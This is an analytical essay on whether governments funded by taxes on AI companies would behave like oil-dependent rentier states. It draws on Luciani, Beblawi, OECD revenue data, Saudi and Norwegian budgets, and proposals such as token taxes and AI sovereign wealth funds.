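AI was already improving fast at some kinds of office work before the essays appeared. Drago and Laine report that the best models solved 4.4 per cent of a set of real programming problems in 2023 and 49 per cent by the beginning of 2025. They also cite METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. METR's tasks were clearly defined software engineering tasks, and Drago and Laine expect vaguer work that depends on context to take longer to automate.

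The wider economy has changed much less. Drago and Laine saw early signs that firms were hiring fewer junior analysts, but in September 2026 *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* still described the economic effects of AI as modest. Modest effects fall far short of the second step of the argument, but they may understate what is coming, because companies adopt new technology slowly. They have to make other investments and reorganise their work before they benefit, and productivity often dips before it rises.

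### Remedies other than redistribution

Drago and Laine doubt that political reforms alone would last, so they also want to keep people economically useful. They favour AI tools that make workers more productive over agents that replace them, and they would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. They call for better defences against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI, partly because a disaster could lead governments to put all advanced AI under central control. Their political reforms include stricter campaign finance and anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures. They admit that people can't compete with AI indefinitely, even with better tools. They hope that each person will eventually have AI agents that earn money for them and rely on that person's judgement. The state would tax the person's income, so it would still depend on its citizens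 for revenue, much as a production state does.

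## Would a state funded by AI be an allocation state?

A government that taxes its own AI companies raises its money at home, as a production state does. Drago and Laine still compare it to an oil exporter, because it would no longer need its citizens' work. The income that Luciani and Beblawi wrote about comes from abroad, goes straight to the government and takes few people to produce. Income from AI need not have all these features, and a country that sells AI is in a very different position from one that buys it.

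### Does the money come from abroad?

A country whose AI companies sell to foreigners comes closest to Luciani's allocation state. If a bank in London pays an American company more to use a model than the company spends to supply it, the difference is external rent, which the United States can tax. But the company also has American customers, and whatever they pay above cost is internal rent.

Beblawi excluded internal rent because a productive sector at home has to pay it. In 1987, any such sector was made up of workers. If AI replaced labor, a country could have a productive sector without workers, and its government could live on internal rent without needing workers or foreign customers.

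A country that hosts data centers for foreign companies is more like Egypt, which collects tolls on the Suez Canal. The income can be external, and few people produce it. But the host supplies land, electricity and permits, while the scarce model belongs to someone else. Ships have few alternatives to Suez, whereas a company can build its next data center in another country. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes a tax on data-center electricity that Virginia's lawmakers approved, apparently the first of its kind in the United States, and warns that such taxes may lead companies to look for cheaper jurisdictions. A host could charge much more if it had something rivals lacked, such as ample spare electricity.

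A country that buys its AI from abroad pays external rent instead of receiving it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models this rent as a licence fee that Britain pays to the United States or China. Such a country could lose taxes on wages and get little in return. It would remain a production state, but with a shrinking tax base. It could still get income from abroad by buying shares in foreign AI companies, which would make it a rentier state in the early twentieth-century sense.

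### Companies collect the rent first

Oil states usually own a large part of the business that earns their rent. For 2025, the Norwegian government expected a net 656 billion kroner from petroleum, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues*. It expected about 42 per cent of that to come from the state's own stakes in oil and gas fields and its dividend from the energy company Equinor, and nearly all the rest from taxes.

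The leading AI companies are mostly private, so a government gets only what it manages to tax. *Position* points out that digital companies can avoid tax by transferring their intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries and recording the profits there. An oil field can't be moved this way, but even in Saudi Arabia the income of the national oil company, Aramco, and that of the state can diverge. In the first nine months of 2026, Aramco's profit rose by 34.2 per cent while the government's oil revenue fell by 1.3 per cent, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Aramco's Profits to State Budget Revenue* (2026).

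A government with profitable AI companies may therefore resemble an oil government before the nationalisations of the 1970s. Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence of a resource curse in that earlier period, which is some reason to doubt that AI rent would have the political effects of oil while it stays in private hands. Very rich companies can still influence a government in other ways.

### How many people produce it, and will it last?

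AI companies need few employees for the income they earn, but their customers still rely on workers. A law firm that pays for a model so that its lawyers can work faster earns that money partly through the lawyers' work, so many people are still involved in producing the rent. The comparison with oil becomes close only if AI replaces the lawyers, as Drago and Laine assume it will.

The rent from AI can run out even though AI itself does not. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the owner of a slightly better model can charge. Wossnig cites the writer Dave Friedman, who says that the price of a token, the small unit of text by which AI companies bill, has been falling about two-hundred-fold a year. Rent need not fall with the price, because costs also fall and people use more tokens. If models became cheap and interchangeable, some of the rent might go to the owners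 of chips and computing capacity, and the rest would reach customers as lower prices.

Wossnig thinks the rent is more likely to grow, as AI becomes essential and fewer companies control the market. He sets it at about an eighth of output in his main simulations and calls this a floor. In other runs it reaches a quarter, and in the extreme case almost half. He assumes these figures to see what follows from them, and strong competition from open-weight models would make even the lowest too high.

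### A state that no longer needs its workers

Suppose a state raises 100 a year, of which 80 depends on wages. It spends 2 on education, which lifts wages by 5 per cent and so brings in another 4, twice what the state spent. Later, AI does most of the work. The state still raises 100, but only 20 depends on wages and 80 comes from taxes on AI profits, 30 of it earned abroad. The same spending on education now brings in only 1, so the state loses 1. With these figures, the fiscal reason to educate disappears once less than 40 of the revenue depends on wages.

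Yet only 30 per cent of this state's income comes from abroad, which is below the 40 per cent threshold usually attributed to Luciani, so it is not an allocation state by his definition. The table adds an oil state and an AI exporter whose citizens still work. Their figures are invented too.

| State | Revenue that depends on wages | Revenue from abroad | Return on spending 2 on education | Above 40 per cent from abroad? |
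|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 | 0 | 4 | No |
| After AI replaces most work | 20 | 30 | 1 | No |
| Oil exporter | 10 | 90 | 0.5 | Yes |
| AI exporter with many workers | 55 | 45 | 2.75 | Yes |

An oil exporter depends on foreigners for revenue and needs little of its citizens' labor, because foreigners buy the oil and few people are needed to extract it. A state funded by AI can have one of these traits without the other. The state that has lost its reason to educate falls below Luciani's threshold for foreign revenue, while the AI exporter above the threshold still profits from its schools. The threshold would therefore be a poor warning sign for the problem that worries Drago and Laine. The share of revenue that depends on people's work would be a better one.

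The state in the second row would also behave differently from an oil state. Most of its income would still rise and fall with the domestic economy, so it would need an economic policy as well as an expenditure policy. If spending 2 on power stations raised AI profits by 5 per cent, the state's income would rise by 4. The state would also have to bargain with its taxpayers, the most important of which would be AI companies. Like the English nobles in Boucoyannis's account, these companies might organise to limit the state's power, while ordinary citizens would have much less reason to.

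The example leaves out several things, including that education takes years to affect wages and that AI companies may need educated people for longer than other employers do. A state that raises 100 can also easily afford to lose 1 on its schools. Without a fiscal reason to educate people, the state would need other reasons to fund schools, such as votes or a belief that education is worth having.

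### How governments raise money now

No rich country is close to the second row of the table. According to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), social security contributions supplied 25.5 per cent of tax revenue in the average OECD country in 2023, the latest year with final figures for every member, and personal income tax supplied 23.7 per cent. Employees' pay accounted for most of the income tax in all 29 countries that reported a breakdown. If social security contributions fall entirely on wages, labor supplies between 37 and 49 per cent of tax revenue.

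VAT and other consumption taxes supplied another 31.3 per cent, much of which people pay out of their wages. Taxes on corporate profits brought in 11.9 per cent, slightly more than the 11.5 per cent that Drago and Laine give for 2022. AI companies pay only part of these taxes on profits.

Governments have recently relied more on labor for revenue. The OECD (2025) reports that between 2023 and 2024, revenue from personal income tax rose in 28 of 36 countries and social security contributions grew as a share of GDP in 26. It attributes the rise in income tax revenue to higher effective tax rates on labor, which governments introduced because of spending pressure.

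Drago and Laine suggest watching for the point at which such countries' revenue starts to look like that of Norway or Saudi Arabia. They put oil's share of government revenue at about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The Norwegian figure is still about right. In *The Revised National Budget*, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance estimates that petroleum will supply 29 per cent of government revenue in 2026. The Saudi figure is now well out of date, as oil supplied 54.55 per cent of the government's revenue in 2025, according to TradeArabia's *Saudi Arabia's 2025 budget deficit rises to $73bn*.

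In 2011, only 7 per cent of Saudi revenue came from outside oil, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مستويات قياسية للإيرادات غير النفطية تعيد هيكلة دخل السعودية* (2026). The share was 27 per cent in 2015 and briefly reached 60 per cent in 2020, during the pandemic, which put oil at 40 per cent, exactly Luciani's threshold. In 2026 the non-oil share was 45 per cent, though in the third quarter oil again brought in less than other sources, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Growth in Non-Oil Revenue Bolsters Saudi Budget Resilience* (2026). A bad year for oil, as well as reform, can thus move a country towards or across the threshold.

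The Saudi budget also counts against the claim in *Position* about abject poverty in Saudi Arabia and Oman, which Oman's record already contradicts. The 2027 budget gives education, health, social development and municipal services about 544 billion of 1,390 billion riyals, more than twice as much as the military, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). In 2025, government employees' pay made up 41 per cent of spending, according to TradeArabia. A budget doesn't measure poverty, but this spending is hard to reconcile with a state that has stopped looking after its people. Saudi Arabia looks much more like Luciani's allocation state than the state *Position* describes.

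### What taxes on AI would change

If AI replaced labor gradually, governments would have to find new things to tax. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a government can raise from taxes on labor falls towards zero as capital takes a larger share of national income. *Position* gives their formula for this maximum as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

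α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxes discourage people from working. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of GDP when capital receives 40 per cent of income, and 9.5 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent. OECD governments collected an average of 34.1 per cent of GDP from all taxes in 2024.

Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxation from labor to consumption as long as people remain the main consumers. A constant tax on consumption works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth, so it also reaches people who live on what they own. But it cannot make a government depend on people who live on its payments. If the government gives someone 100 and she spends it all on goods with a 20 per cent tax added, the government gets back about 17 of its own money. New revenue has to come from people who spend profits, savings or wages.

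In a later stage, AI systems might use much of what they produce to build more AI instead of supplying human consumers. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI capital directly. They compare setting this tax to harvesting, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 per cent. At both stages they would also heavily tax rent, which is what a company earns beyond what it needs to stay in business, because the company will carry on if the government takes some of it.

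*Position* proposes a token tax for the period when people are still the main consumers. The tax would add a percentage to the price of AI at the point of sale. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens for the government. If they could not verify it from outside the model, they would use a typical figure for that kind of model, and if that failed, they would inspect the system itself. The money would go to the country where people use the AI, wherever the model runs, so countries that import AI would also gain.

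Friedman objects that AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens and could reduce the count without changing the service. A tax on the price largely avoids this problem. He also argues that taxing domestic providers would in effect subsidize foreign ones, but a tax at the point of sale applies to both. Such a tax would be much harder to collect from companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, which *Position* treats as an unsolved problem.

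Wossnig's simulation suggests a more basic difficulty. When a country imports AI, the rent leaves as a licence fee, so taxes on corporate profits, robots, computing or tokens largely miss it. Only a levy on what foreign companies earn in the country, or on payments as they cross the border, captures much of it. The token tax in *Position* is somewhat like such a levy because it depends on the price of sales, but it exempts sales to businesses. The bank in London would therefore pay no token tax on a model that replaced its staff, although this kind of AI most reduces the revenue from taxes on wages.

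In the simulation, foreigners end up owning about 70 per cent of the importing country's capital, and a tax on residents' wealth doesn't apply to them. In a country that owns its AI, the rent stays at home but goes to few people. Wealth taxes there reduce the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is complete concentration. Income tax combined with a basic income hardly changes it. Wossnig presents these as conditional results rather than forecasts, and the share of AI that foreigners own is an assumption of the model.

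Whether a tax on imported AI produces external income depends on who bears it. If a foreign company cuts its price to keep its customers, it pays part of the tax out of its rent. If it passes the whole tax on, the country's own residents pay. A country that imports AI could therefore become even partly an allocation state by taxing it only if foreign companies bore some of the tax. *Position* leaves the question of who would bear it to future research.

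Some economists would tax AI for reasons other than revenue. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people will invest less in their own education if AI lowers the extra pay it brings. Firms may also prefer to invest in AI rather than in training, since employees with new skills can demand higher wages. He suggests taxing AI and using the money to subsidise education. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find in their model that a government should subsidise AI at first and tax it only when office workers begin to consider manual jobs.

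Myerson's subsidy would strengthen people's incentive to study, but not the government's incentive to pay for their education. In the worked example, the state would still spend 2 to get back 1. It would do so only if it wanted educated citizens for their own sake, or faced voters who did. But Myerson thinks the growth of a literate middle class may have helped democracy to spread, and he worries that AI could reverse that by allowing fewer people to run larger organisations.

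### Paying citizens from AI revenue

A government with enough AI revenue could pay everyone an income, which would prevent the destitution that Drago and Laine predict. But citizens would be in much the same position as those of an allocation state. They would live on money they had little part in producing, from a government that could cut the payments without losing revenue. The more fully the payments replaced wages, the more people would depend on them.

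One reply is that a legal right differs from a favor. Beblawi describes how Saudi rulers gave land to relatives, ministers and anyone else they wanted to please, and how the government was often the most generous buyer when the recipients sold it. People saw government contracts as royal favors too. A ruler can reward supporters with such gifts because he chooses who receives them, which he could not do with an equal payment fixed by law and enforced by independent courts. Equal payments would also weaken the incentive Luciani described for each person to manoeuvre for a larger share. If the government cut the payments, everyone would have the same complaint and a reason to act together.

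Citizens could also own the source of the income. Korinek and Lockwood discuss sovereign wealth funds and "Universal Basic Capital", which would give people broad ownership of AI companies. Faivre and Cen describe two American proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would start a public fund with a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed the American Equity Fund, which would distribute gains from owning AI capital.

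Income from shares held by a state fund reaches the government first, as oil income does. If citizens own the shares themselves, the government is no longer the main recipient, and it would have to seize their property to stop the income. That is harder than cutting a benefit, though oil governments did seize the property of powerful foreign companies in the 1970s.

Ownership would not restore everything that people lose with their work. Shareholders can't strike, and a share pays the same dividend whether or not its owner went to school, so a state that taxed those dividends would still have little fiscal reason to educate anyone. Paler's experiment in Java suggests that citizens might at least continue to monitor the government's use of its own share of the money, provided that they could find out how it was spent.
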